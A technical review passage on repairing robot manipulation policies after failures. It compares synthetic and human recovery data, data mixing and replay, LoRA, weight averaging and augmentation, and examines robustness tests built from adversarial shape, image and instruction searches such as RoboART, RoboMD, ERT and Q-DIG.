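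### Whether synthetic recoveries can replace human ones

A fair test of human against synthetic recoveries would collect equal numbers of each from the same failure states and train a copy of the same policy on each set. *RoboCoEvo*, *VLAMotor* and *Recova* don't include this comparison, and the closest results are mixed.

*SynthDemo-RL* compared human and synthetic demonstrations of ordinary simulated tasks. Both sets had the same number of episodes, drew starting states from the same source, and were used to train the same kind of policy for the same time. Policies trained on the synthetic set had an average success rate of 56.7%, compared with 97.7% for the human set, even though the synthetic set contained only successes. On one group of tasks, the synthetic demonstrations were about as varied as the human ones, so a lack of variety doesn't explain that group's 42.5-point gap. Limiting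 the generator to human speeds closed only 4.9 points of it.

In the trash-collection test of *RoboCoEvo*, by contrast, the policy trained on synthetic recoveries did better, succeeding in 23 of 40 trials, compared with 14 for the policy trained on a similar amount of ordinary successes. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time. The ordinary data took people about 16 hours to produce, though half of it came from the policy's own successful rollouts rather than human demonstrations. None of the ordinary data targeted failures, so the result supports choosing the right starting states but doesn't show that software corrects a given failure as well as a person does.

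The two experiments also used synthetic data for different purposes. *SynthDemo-RL* used it to teach whole tasks. *RoboCoEvo* started from policies that already worked and kept the original demonstrations as half of the training data, including 200 human demonstrations for each BEHAVIOR-1K task. Synthetic recoveries may be good enough to fill gaps in human data even if they can't replace all of it.

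*EgoRecovery* found a similar limit on replacing robot recovery data with human data. It combined recoveries recorded on the robot with ones that people performed themselves, which are easier to collect. A mix of 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones gave a recovery rate of 85%, compared with 60% for 80 robot recoveries alone. A mix of 20 robot recoveries and 600 human ones did worse than the 50-and-300 mix.

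For repair, the most practical use of automatic recoveries may be to reduce the operator's workload. In *FailPoint-X*, ten corrections took about five minutes per failure. At that pace, 1,000 failures would take a person roughly 84 hours. If software solved 800 of them, the remaining 200 would take about 17 hours, and probably longer because they would tend to be the difficult ones.

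## Mixing failure data with ordinary data

Whether people or software produce the recoveries, engineers usually have far fewer of them than ordinary demonstrations, and have to decide how often training should draw on each. The mixing ratio f is the share of training samples that come from failure data. For a policy that learns by imitation, training minimizes

L(π) = f · L_fail(π) + (1 − f) · L_nominal(π)

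where L_fail and L_nominal are the average errors on the two datasets.

If f is too high, the policy may forget nominal tasks or memorize the few failure cases it keeps seeing. If f is too low, the failures may not change its behaviour at all. Practice varies widely. *RoboCoEvo* samples equally from both kinds of data, while Luo and colleagues kept 80% ordinary driving. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which adds expert recoveries to the LIBERO demonstrations, three of the original task suites together supply only 11% of the mixture.

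### 200 failures among 10,000 demonstrations

Suppose engineers have 10,000 nominal demonstrations and 200 failure demonstrations, and training samples whole demonstrations uniformly, 100,000 times. About 2% of the samples will be failure demonstrations.

| Share of failure data | Times the policy sees each failure demonstration | Times it sees each nominal one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (uniform) | 10 | 10 |
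| 10% | 50 | 9 |
| 30% | 150 | 7 |
| 50% | 250 | 5 |

After 150 repetitions, the policy may produce the right grasp because it recognizes the mug's exact position on the table rather than the thick handle. The training error falls either way. The risk is greater if the demonstrations cover few distinct failures. With ten corrections per failure, as in *FailPoint-X*, the 200 demonstrations cover only 20 failures, and the policy trains on each failure 1,500 times. Testing the policy on other thick handles in other positions would show whether it had memorized those 20 failures. Collecting 2,000 failure demonstrations would cut the repetitions to 15 each without lowering f.

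*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how narrow data causes this problem. The researchers fine-tuned a version of π₀ on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task, such as wiping a whiteboard, all recorded in one environment. With the usual methods, the policy succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time in that environment but 30 to 50% with other objects, backgrounds or camera views. In simulation, longer training also made the policy worse at other tasks and eventually at the new task itself. Tuning the learning rate and training length did not remove the overfitting.

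These figures change if the training program samples single steps instead of whole demonstrations, as many do. If a recovery lasts 150 steps, 150 draws from it cover each step only about once, which is much less repetition than in the table. Recoveries also tend to be shorter than full demonstrations. If they last 50 steps and nominal demonstrations last 200, sampling uniformly over steps gives recoveries 0.5% of the samples instead of 2%.

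If failure demonstrations make up 2% of the training data, a batch of 32 samples, used for one weight update, contains none of them about half the time. At 30%, it contains about ten. A low share can still work if thick handles look clearly different from ordinary ones, because the ordinary data then doesn't contradict the correction. If the camera can't tell them apart, imitation reproduces the proportions in the data, so the policy would use the corrected grasp on about 2% of all mugs, regardless of handle thickness. Raising the share to 30% would only increase that to about 30% of mugs.

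Policies trained without failure data in *EgoRecovery* never recovered. Adding 300 human demonstrations of successful tasks to 50 robot demonstrations left the recovery rate at 0%, while adding 50 robot recoveries instead raised it to 52.5%.

### How much original data to replay

Replay means continuing to train on data the policy has already learned from. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measured how much of it a VLA needs. Two VLAs, π₀ and GR00T N1.5, learned LIBERO tasks one after another by imitation. During each new task, training also used a small random sample of the data from every earlier one. Forgetting of task k is the average, over all later tasks τ, of

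c(k, k) − c(k, τ)

where c(k, τ) is the success rate on task k after training on task τ.

When training kept 20% of the earlier data, two vision-language-action models (VLAs) forgot little. On average, π₀ improved by 2 points on old tasks and GR00T lost 3, while three small policies without pretraining lost 13 to 25. With 2% of the data, the VLAs lost about 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all of them forgot almost everything. The VLAs therefore needed much less of the earlier data than the small policies, but they still needed some. Without any, π₀ lost 70 points and GR00T 75 on one group of tasks. A penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks barely helped.

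Some of the lost skill was quick to restore. When π₀ trained again on a forgotten task, it regained its best success rate in 6 to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy needed 33 to 187%.

These percentages describe how much old data to store, not how often to sample it. The policy could memorize a very small replay set if it is sampled very often. The experiments also added new tasks, whereas a repair usually changes how the policy handles a task it already knows. A repair might cause less forgetting because the movements are similar, or more because the new data contradicts the old.

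### Why studies of forgetting disagree

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting without any replay. They used reinforcement learning and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict how the weights can change. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank of the adapter is 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

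The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on one task after another, then removed parts of their method to find out which ones prevented forgetting:

| Training on LIBERO-Spatial | Final average success | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |
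| A small policy instead of the VLA | 13.1% | 11.4 |

The small policy's forgetting looks moderate mainly because its success rate had little room to fall. With the full method, forgetting stayed below 1 point even when every task had its own camera position, lighting or robot position, which adversarial searches typically vary.

In both studies, VLAs trained by imitation without replay lost 70 points or more. Imitation raises the probability of whatever action the data contains, even if the policy previously gave it a very low probability. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the policy already produces, so the policy tends to move away from its old behaviour gradually. A corrective demonstration often shows a movement that the policy would never have produced, which makes it useful for repair but also more likely to disturb other behaviour. Engineers who train on such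 demonstrations should therefore plan to replay original data.

Adapter size seems to matter less than having an adapter. Raising the rank from 32 to 512 increased forgetting only from 0.3 to 0.6 points, although it made the typical change to a layer about as complex as in training without LoRA. Hu, Shim and colleagues found that training without LoRA changed some layers far more than others, and they suspect that the layers that changed most lost what they had learned. However, they also found that VLAs that generate continuous actions by gradually removing noise often need a lower rank.

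To make LoRA sufficient for imitation, *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes robot actions as ordinary language, so that the new training data resembles what the vision-language model originally learned from. Penalizing the policy for moving too far from its old action probabilities also limits how much it changes. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training collapsed without this penalty.

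Studies also measure different abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could still answer questions about images after training on robot data. On one test, POPE, the score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a score this low probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of image-question data did not prevent the loss. This ability may matter more for a robot that has to interpret unfamiliar instructions than for one that only picks up mugs.

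### Weights that follow failure rates

Training can also sample each kind of failure in proportion to its failure rate on a map like that of Luo and colleagues. Suppose failures make up 30% of the samples, and the policy fails with 60% of thick handles and 20% of handles near the rim. Failures with thick handles then make up 22.5% of all samples, and failures with rim handles make up 7.5%.

Hu, Shim and colleagues tried a simple version, doubling the training episodes on the task with the lowest success. In three settings, this closed a gap of about 5 points between learning tasks one at a time and learning them all together. They used reinforcement learning, which can generate new attempts, whereas giving more weight to demonstrations from a fixed set repeats the same ones more often. If only 20 of the 200 failure demonstrations concern rim handles, giving those 20 a 22.5% share of training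 repeats each one 1,125 times.

### Averaging the old and new policies

Yadav and colleagues reduce both forgetting and overfitting after training is over. They average each weight of the original policy, θ_pre, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned policy, θ_ft:

θ = (1 − α) θ_pre + α θ_ft

The result is the old policy at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. Engineers can try several values without retraining. Yadav and colleagues chose α on one altered scene and tested the result on two others. On real robots, the averaged policy succeeded nearly 80% of the time at wiping a whiteboard and over 60% at putting plates in a rack, in scenes where the usual methods reached 30 to 50%. It also matched the original policy on 44 other real tasks.

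Averaging worked better when the fine-tuned policy had also replayed original data. It helped more when the original policy had learned from more varied data, and less in simulation, where the original policy had seen few kinds of scene. In simulation, averaging only the language-model part of the VLA worked about as well as averaging everything. If α was too small, the averaged policy could hardly do the new task.

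That drawback is clearer where there was little forgetting to prevent. When Hu, Shim and colleagues added weight averaging to their reinforcement learning, final success on LIBERO-Spatial dropped from 81.2% to 66.0%. When engineers repair a policy, a small α might similarly bring back the failure they were trying to fix, so they need to rerun the found failures on the averaged policy.

### A correction module over a frozen policy

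*FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the original weights unchanged and trains a small module that adjusts the policy's internal state just before it becomes an action. The module contains eight networks that can each propose a different adjustment, and a router that picks one adjustment or leaves the state alone. It adds 17.3 million trainable parameters, about 0.5% of the whole VLA.

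Yu and colleagues ran π₀.₅ on four simulated two-armed tasks and collected 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts for each. A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, marked where each failure began. The successful demonstrations taught the module which adjustments lead to useful actions, while the rollouts taught it when to intervene, using three rules:

- *Preserve:* make no adjustment in states from reliable successes or from before a failure began.
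- *Redirect:* after a failure begins, move the internal state towards similar states from successful rollouts.
- *Trust:* keep the adjustment small.

This method needs no corrective demonstrations. The average success rates on the four tasks were:

| Method | Same kind of scene as in training | Scenes with new clutter, lighting and textures |
|---|---|---|
| Original π₀.₅ policy | 49.5% | 28.0% |
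| Training all weights on successful demonstrations | 52.75% | 32.75% |
| The module, trained only on successful demonstrations | 49.25% | 30.5% |
| FailPatch | 60.5% | 37.5% |

Most of the gain came from the failed rollouts rather than the extra parameters. Success in the familiar scenes rose from 49.25% with no failures to 53% with 10 per task, 58.5% with 30 and 60.5% with 50. The simulated result may be somewhat optimistic because the chosen settings also scored best on those same test scenes. On three real tasks, with 30 trials each, success rose from 41.1% to 57.8%. The methods were tested in separate blocks, however, so a change in the set-up between them could have affected the comparison.

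Even with the policy frozen, performance on ordinary tasks may still get worse, because the router can intervene when nothing is wrong. A simple classifier that read the same internal states distinguished normal from failing ones with only 74% balanced accuracy. Yu and colleagues report no tests of the module on the other 46 of the original policy's 50 tasks. Engineers can switch the module off for those tasks, which restores the original policy exactly.

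The module also learns all its actions from successful demonstrations. It might correct a slightly misaligned grasp, but if no demonstration shows how to hold a thick handle, it has no example of the right movement.

### Image augmentation during reinforcement learning

Augmentation alters training images to add variety, and is a common remedy for memorization. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) tests where to apply it when a VLA learns by PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the robot's actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions help determine which actions to reinforce, and the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

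They trained π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.5 on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Spatial, for up to 300 rounds of 512 episodes. "Overlay" blends each camera image equally with a random photograph. "Shift" moves the image by up to 10 pixels. The robot always acted on clean images, and only the training updates used altered ones. The final test covered 1,662 LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or sensor noise:

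| Training | π₀.₅, original tasks | π₀.₅, changed tasks | GR00T, original tasks | GR00T, changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.8% | 56.7% | 42.0% | 27.0% |
| No augmentation | 93.2% | 73.9% | 95.4% | 66.0% |
| Overlay for actor and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Overlay for actor only | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overlay for critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 66.0% |
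| Shift for critic only | 95.8% | 78.9% | 96.4% | 76.0% |
| Both for critic only | 93.6% | 75.9% | 95.4% | 69.0% |

Augmenting the actor's images destroyed both policies. Grooten and Vanschoren think the altered images made the actor produce too many bad actions, so PPO clipped a large share of its updates. Augmenting only the critic's images avoided this and made both policies more robust, but it required a second pass through the VLA's large vision-language part in every training step.

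They recommend augmenting the critic but never the actor, choosing the type of augmentation that most resembles the model's weakest condition, and keeping its strength moderate. Overlay raised π₀.₅'s success under sensor noise from 40.7% to 67.8%. Shift raised GR00T's success with changed cameras from 39.4% to 58.8%, whereas overlay lowered it to 34.0%. For π₀.₅, every overlay strength from 10% to 90% beat no augmentation, and 50% worked best.

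The advice about the actor has the strongest support, since success collapsed on both models. The size of the gains is less certain because each configuration was trained only once. On camera changes and sensor noise, π₀.₅ without augmentation was ahead for much of training, by as much as 12 points at round 200, and fell behind only in the last quarter. Grooten and Vanschoren measured the variation between repeated tests of the same model, but not between repeated training runs.

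The experiment used no failure data or real robots, so it doesn't show that augmentation would keep a policy from memorizing 200 failure demonstrations. The warning about the actor also doesn't extend to imitation. Yu and colleagues, for instance, kept π₀.₅'s standard image augmentation when they trained their module on demonstrations.

### A regression test for nominal conditions

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Yadav and colleagues tested the new task where they had recorded it, the same task in altered scenes, and other tasks that the original policy could do. A test for a repair also needs harmless scenes that resemble the failures, like the empty streets that Luo and colleagues paired with their pedestrian scenes:

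| Test set | Mug example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks in nominal conditions | Ordinary mugs in ordinary positions | Forgetting of the repaired task |
| Tasks outside the repair | Opening a drawer, stacking bowls | Forgetting elsewhere |
| Harmless scenes that resemble the failures | A thin handle painted to look thick, or an ordinary mug where the failed ones stood | Using the correction where it isn't needed |

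Both policies should run on the same scenes. Engineers should record how long each attempt takes as well as whether it succeeds, since a policy that pauses before every mug could still succeed. They should also report each task's success rate separately, because a drop from 95% to 45% on one task in ten lowers the average by only 5 points. The original wording of each command should be tested separately too, given how much OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped after training on rephrasings.

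Small drops in success rate take many rollouts to detect. If nominal success falls from 95% to 93%, as in the mug example, engineers need about 2,200 independent rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Fifty rollouts per policy are enough to detect a very large drop, but not one this small.

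## Improvement on the failures that were found

The weakest claim about a repaired policy is that it now succeeds on the failures it was retrained on, since it could do so by memorizing them. This is still worth testing, because retraining can fail even here if the task is impossible, the corrections are wrong, or the new data makes up too little of the training mixture.

### How the search deforms a plug

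Goel and colleagues searched for object shapes that cause failures in policies for grasping household objects, opening drawers and pushing a USB plug into a socket. They retrained only the plug policies.

They represent the plug as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. They choose handle points on it that the search may move and anchor points that stay in place. A vision-language model can choose the handle points from pictures of the object, but it sometimes failed on industrial parts such as USB connectors, so users can also choose them by hand.

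Moving the handle points alone would leave spikes in the surface. To spread the change smoothly, the program gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn. It then finds the corner positions V that minimize

‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖K_a V − T_a‖²

J contains the matrices for all the triangles, and L, ∇ and A come from the original mesh. The first term is small when the triangles stretch and turn according to J. The second term is small when the anchor points, K_a V, stay at their intended positions, T_a, and λ sets how strictly the program enforces this. The program adjusts J until the handle points reach the positions that the search proposed.

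The search tests ten shapes per round for ten rounds, moving a random half of the handle points each time. Each shape gets 128 simulated insertions with the plug and socket in varying positions, so a full search uses about 12,800 insertions. Searching one object with one policy takes between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card.

### Results on the training shapes

Goel and colleagues retrained two copies of one plug policy with PPO, each on one deformed shape and the normal plug. They also repaired a second policy, which receives the plug's shape as a cloud of points from depth cameras, by training it on five deformed shapes and the normal plug together. The simulated success rates were:

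| Policy and training shapes | Deformed shapes, before | Deformed shapes, after | Normal plug, before | Normal plug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, shape 1 | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| First policy, shape 2 | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Point-cloud policy, five shapes | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |

They then tried the first policy and its two repaired copies on a real arm with printed plugs, using 40 trials per shape and no further training:

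| Policy | Normal plug | Shape 1 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Repaired on shape 1 | 85% | 90% | Not reported |
| Repaired on shape 2 | 95% | Not reported | 82.5% |

Both shapes could be learned by trial and error. The simulator was also informative, since the repairs learned in it worked on the real arm. A policy that had only exploited a fault in the simulated physics would probably have failed with the printed plugs.

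The policies also did not memorize a single movement, since the plug's starting position relative to the socket varied between trials. Bad luck during the search can't explain much of the gain either, because success rates before repair were also low in the physical trials.

The experiment has no comparison with a policy given the same amount of extra training on the normal plug alone. Such training seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 25% to 87.8%, but it could explain part of it.

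### Whether the normal plug got worse

Goel and colleagues conclude that their repairs work "without degrading performance on the original shape". This holds for two of the three repaired policies. For the policy repaired on shape 1, simulated success with the normal plug fell from 96% to 87.5%, so its failure rate roughly tripled. If both figures come from 128 trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

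In physical trials, the same policy succeeded with the normal plug 85% of the time after the repair, compared with 90% before. The difference is two insertions in 40, and 40 trials are too few to confirm or rule out the drop seen in simulation.

The policy's inputs may explain the loss. It receives 24 numbers for the positions of the arm's joints, the gripper and the target, and the distance left to cover, but none of them describes the plug. The policy has some memory of earlier steps, so it might infer the shape from how the arm moves on contact. If it cannot, it has to use the same movement for both plugs, and a movement that suits shape 1 may suit the normal plug less well. The point-cloud policy can distinguish the shapes before contact, and it did not get worse with the normal plug. However, the copy repaired on shape 2 has the same limited inputs and did not get worse either, so the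 explanation is uncertain.

As with the thick-handled mugs, the repair improves overall performance only if shape 1 is common enough. The break-even point, calculated from the simulated rates, is about 12% of plugs if all the others are normal.

### Shapes the repaired policies did not meet

Every deformed shape in the repair results was also used in training. Goel and colleagues report no tests of the repaired policies on other deformations and no second search, in either the main text or the appendices. They conclude that their method improves robustness without overfitting, but this experiment can't distinguish improved robustness from overfitting.

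Goel and colleagues illustrate an insertion failure in which the plug turns in the gripper when it touches the socket. A policy repaired on shape 1 might have learned to keep any loose plug from turning, or to tilt the gripper by exactly as much as this plug turns. Either policy would score well on shape 1, but only the one that steadies the plug would be likely to do well with other shapes.

A first check could have tried each repaired copy on the other copy's training shape. Both printed plugs were available, so this would have taken only 80 more insertions. Other searches on the same policy had also produced shapes to test. The search with handle points chosen by the vision-language model reduced success by 67% relative to the normal plug, to about 31%. The search with a cap on how far the points could move reduced it by 61%, to about 38%. These success rates show that the shapes were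 different from the two used for training.

A later thesis, Goel's *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), does test on new objects. Goel trained a generative model on the results of earlier searches to propose harmful deformations in seconds instead of hours, then retrained the grasping policy on a mixture of original and deformed objects. On objects kept out of training, grasp success was up to 21% higher in simulation and 30% higher on a real robot than for a policy retrained only on the original objects. Retraining alone doesn't explain the gain, because both policies were retrained.

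### Predicting failures from edited images

A simulator makes it cheap to test a deformed plug, but building one that reproduces what a robot's cameras see in a particular room can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid this by editing photographs. Their method, RoboART, predicts how often a policy will fail in a new condition without running the robot there:

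1. People list the changes they want to check, such as blue lighting or a person near the table.
2. An image-generation model applies each change to photographs taken at the start of ordinary attempts. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
3. The policy processes the edited image, and RoboART compares its internal activations with those for ordinary training images. If the average distance to the closest few exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as an anomaly.
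4. The predicted success rate is 1 − α, where α is the share of edited images that it flags.

RoboART sets the threshold so that the predicted success rate matches the actual rate in ordinary conditions. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 90% of the images with a different table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

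This method ranks conditions that people chose and does not search for new ones. It also misses changes that don't show up on camera, such as a heavier object. The edits are imperfect too, since changing the colour of the light, for example, leaves the shadows as they were.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials, with two grasping policies and twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table surface, four added objects, a person standing nearby and a changed table height. The average difference between predicted and measured success was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of that is noise, since they measured each success rate in only about 20 attempts. The predictions were good enough to identify a surprising weakness in one policy, whose success fell from about 65% to 10% when the table's height changed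 by a few centimetres. A person close to the table made almost no difference.

### Gains with and without new data

For the repair, Majumdar and colleagues took the policy with the more accurate predictions and collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART ranked worst, which took about an hour per condition. They then continued training the policy on batches of 80% original and 20% new data. Since there were over 3,000 original demonstrations, each new one appeared in training at least two and a half times as often as an old one.

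| Condition | New demonstrations | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Blue light, blue table, changed table height | About 100 each | 2 to 7 times higher |
| Red or green light, red or green table | None | 2 to 5 times higher |
| Ordinary conditions | None | Higher |
| Four added objects, a person nearby | None | Not reported |

In the second row, the policy improved in conditions that were absent from its new data, a kind of improvement Goel and colleagues did not test for. A plausible reason is that training on the blue scenes made it rely less on colour in general. These conditions still closely resemble the training ones, differing only in the colour of the light or table.

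The policy already performed fairly well with added objects and people, so it had less room to improve in those five conditions. Retesting it there would mainly have shown whether retraining had made it worse.

Reporting gains as multiples can make them sound larger than they are. A sevenfold increase is possible only if the policy's initial success rate was below about 14%, and a rate that low rests on very few successes. If a policy improves from 2 successes in 20 attempts to 14 in 20, its success rate rises sevenfold. If it had started with 3 successes, the same final result would be less than a fivefold increase.

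The experiment also doesn't show that RoboART chose the best conditions for new data. Performance improved even in ordinary conditions, so some of the benefit may have come from additional training or from more varied data of any kind. A comparison policy trained on 300 new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions would have separated these effects. Additional demonstrations in ordinary conditions would probably not have been enough for the changed table height, because the original data contained no examples of it.

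Majumdar and colleagues leave repeated rounds of prediction to future work. RoboART measures how unfamiliar an image is to the policy by comparing it with a set of reference images. If the new demonstrations were added to that set, RoboART would flag fewer blue scenes in a second round, even if the robot had not learned to grasp in them.

### Training on a few selected failures

Neither experiment compares failures selected by a search with other failures. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) attempt this comparison for a policy that lifts a cube in simulation. They use reinforcement learning to train a second policy that changes the scene. This policy earns a reward when the lifting policy fails, but a smaller one if it keeps choosing the same change. After training, the probabilities it gives to the changes are used to rank the lifting policy's weaknesses.

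The test covers 21 changes to the colour or size of the cube and table, the colour of the robot, and the lighting. Sagar and colleagues retrained the lifting policy on different sets of failures:

| Failures used for retraining | Amount of data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.91% |
| Selected by RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 92.83% |
| Three | 1.29 GB | 75.41% |
| Five | 2.15 GB | 81.25% |
| Six | 2.58 GB | 64.76% |
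| All | 9.00 GB | 85.48% |

Retraining on the selected failures gave the best result with a seventh of the data in the full set. But the design is partly unclear, because the 85.48% result comes from randomly selected failures according to the main text and from all the failures according to the tables. Sagar and colleagues also don't state which of the tested changes each training set included.

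Each failure is 0.43 GB of data, so RoboMD's selection probably contains three changes and the full set all 21. If the success rate is an average over the 21 changes, perfect results on three could raise it by at most 14.3 points. The actual gain was 24.9 points, which would mean that the policy also improved on changes outside its new training data.

The advantage of RoboMD's selection is harder to establish. It beat another set of the same size by 17.4 points, but retraining on six failures instead of five lowered success by 16.5 points, to below that of the original policy. Either the choice of failures matters a lot or results vary widely between training runs. Retraining several times on each set would show which explanation is right.

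## Improvement against a different search of the same kind

A policy can improve on new failures from the search that supplied its training data by learning only the patterns typical of that search. Suppose a program that looks for confusing commands tends to write long, formal ones. A policy retrained on its output may get better at understanding commands in general, or only at handling long, formal ones. Testing the policy on commands from a second program that tends to write in a different style can distinguish these cases, whereas more commands from the first program would probably be long and formal too.

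The design needs two searches, A and B, over the same perturbation type. Engineers retrain one copy of the policy on A's failures and another on B's, keep some failures from each search out of training, and test both copies on both held-out sets. Let S(A, B) be the success rate on B's held-out failures after training on A's, and S₀(B) the original policy's success rate there. The gain is

g(A → B) = S(A, B) − S₀(B)

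If g(A → A) is large and g(A → B) is close to zero, the policy has mostly learned to handle the failures that A tends to find. If both are large, it has learned something about the perturbation type. It also helps to compare g(A → B) with g(B → B), which indicates how much the same training method can achieve with B's own failures.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) used an early version of this test, swapping learned adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but not against those from other runs. Agents trained against three at once still did well after the swap.

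### Three sources of instructions

Srikanth and colleagues applied the design to instructions. They compared three generators, all built on GPT-4o:

- Rephrasing gives the model the original instruction and asks for variants. The model gets no picture of the scene and no feedback from the robot.
- Embodied Red Teaming, or ERT, comes from Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*. The model gets a picture of the scene, and the instructions that made the robot fail become examples for the next round.
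- Q-DIG, Srikanth and colleagues' own search, also uses a picture and earlier instructions, but it asks for a particular style each time.

Q-DIG keeps an archive with one slot for each of eight instruction styles: step-by-step directions, rare or technical words, a tone suited to addressing a person, vague adverbs, needless detail about the movement, wordiness, slang, and references to senses the robot may not have. In each round, the model writes five sets of ten instructions, and the program keeps the most varied set. The robot then attempts the task with each instruction, and a language model labels the style the instruction actually has. An instruction enters the archive if the slot for its style is empty or if its p(1 − p) score is higher than that of the instruction already there. The search ran for six rounds per task, or twelve for π₀.₅, which was harder to make fail.

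On average, Q-DIG covered 97% of the styles for OpenVLA-OFT. By the same classification, ERT's instructions covered 33% and the rephrasings 36%. Q-DIG and ERT are still related, since they use the same model, and five of the eight styles came from Karnik and colleagues' work.

The tests used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. Srikanth and colleagues had also tried LIBERO-Spatial, where each task has its own starting scene, and found that VLAs could solve the tasks from the images alone.

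Each generator produced ten instructions per task. Eight, chosen at random, were used for training, and the other two were held out for testing. The three training sets used the same 50 demonstrations per task, so they differed only in their instructions. The robot attempted each held-out instruction 50 times, for a total of 1,000 rollouts per generator. The original instructions were tested with 500 rollouts.

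### Results for OpenVLA-OFT

| Test instructions | Before retraining | Trained on rephrasings | Trained on ERT | Trained on Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 62.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Unseen rephrasings | 90.3% | 63.4% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| Unseen ERT | 66.2% | 53.3% | 91.1% | 66.9% |
| Unseen Q-DIG | 63.9% | 47.6% | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Average over instructions | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |

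Training on Q-DIG instructions raised success by 25.0 points on unseen Q-DIG instructions but by only 0.7 points on ERT instructions, and it lowered success by 5.6 points on plain rephrasings. Testing only on held-out Q-DIG instructions would therefore have overstated the policy's gain in robustness to wording.

Training on ERT raised success on ERT's unseen instructions by 24.9 points. It raised success on Q-DIG's by 12.5 points, half as much as training on Q-DIG did. Some of this copy's improvement therefore carried over to another search, but a good part of it was specific to ERT.

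With 1,000 rollouts, chance can move a success rate by up to about 3 points either way, so the gain of 12.5 points is distinguishable from zero but the gain of 0.7 is not. However, those rollouts cover only 20 instructions, and a different 20 could give different results. Srikanth and colleagues checked this for one cell of the table by retraining OpenVLA-OFT on five different splits of the Q-DIG instructions, and success on the unseen instructions averaged 87.1%. They did not repeat the check for the results between generators.

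Srikanth and colleagues also tested a retrained policy on a physical arm that pushes a Coke can. They used two of the prompts listed on their project page, both kept out of training. Success rose from 0 to 7 of 10 trials with the first prompt, a very formal command, and from 8 to 9 with the second. The first gain is too large to attribute to chance, but both prompts came from Q-DIG, which also supplied the training instructions.

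### Two other models

The same experiment on π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.6 gave different patterns. The table lists the change in success, in percentage points, relative to each original policy:

| Model and training source | Original | Unseen rephrasings | Unseen ERT | Unseen Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, rephrasings | 0.0 | +5.3 | +10.4 | +4.4 |
| π₀.₅, ERT | −0.4 | +5.2 | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| π₀.₅, Q-DIG | −0.4 | +5.0 | +8.5 | +5.9 |
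| GR00T, rephrasings | −25.4 | +16.2 | +18.0 | +8.7 |
| GR00T, ERT | −30.4 | +1.9 | +23.8 | −0.1 |
| GR00T, Q-DIG | −12.2 | +19.5 | +19.5 | +21.4 |

For π₀.₅, the source of the new instructions hardly mattered. Average success rose from 76.8% to between 82.3% and 82.6% with all three sources. The copy trained on rephrasings did best on ERT's instructions, and the copy trained on ERT did best on Q-DIG's, so the gains did not depend on training and testing with instructions from the same source. Some or all of the gain could have come from the additional training, because Srikanth and colleagues did not train a copy for the same 10,000 extra steps on the original instructions alone.

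The result for GR00T was the opposite of the result for OpenVLA-OFT, so testing only one of the models would have given the wrong idea about the other. GR00T's improvement from training on Q-DIG's instructions carried over almost fully to ERT's, while training on ERT's instructions did not improve its performance on Q-DIG's.

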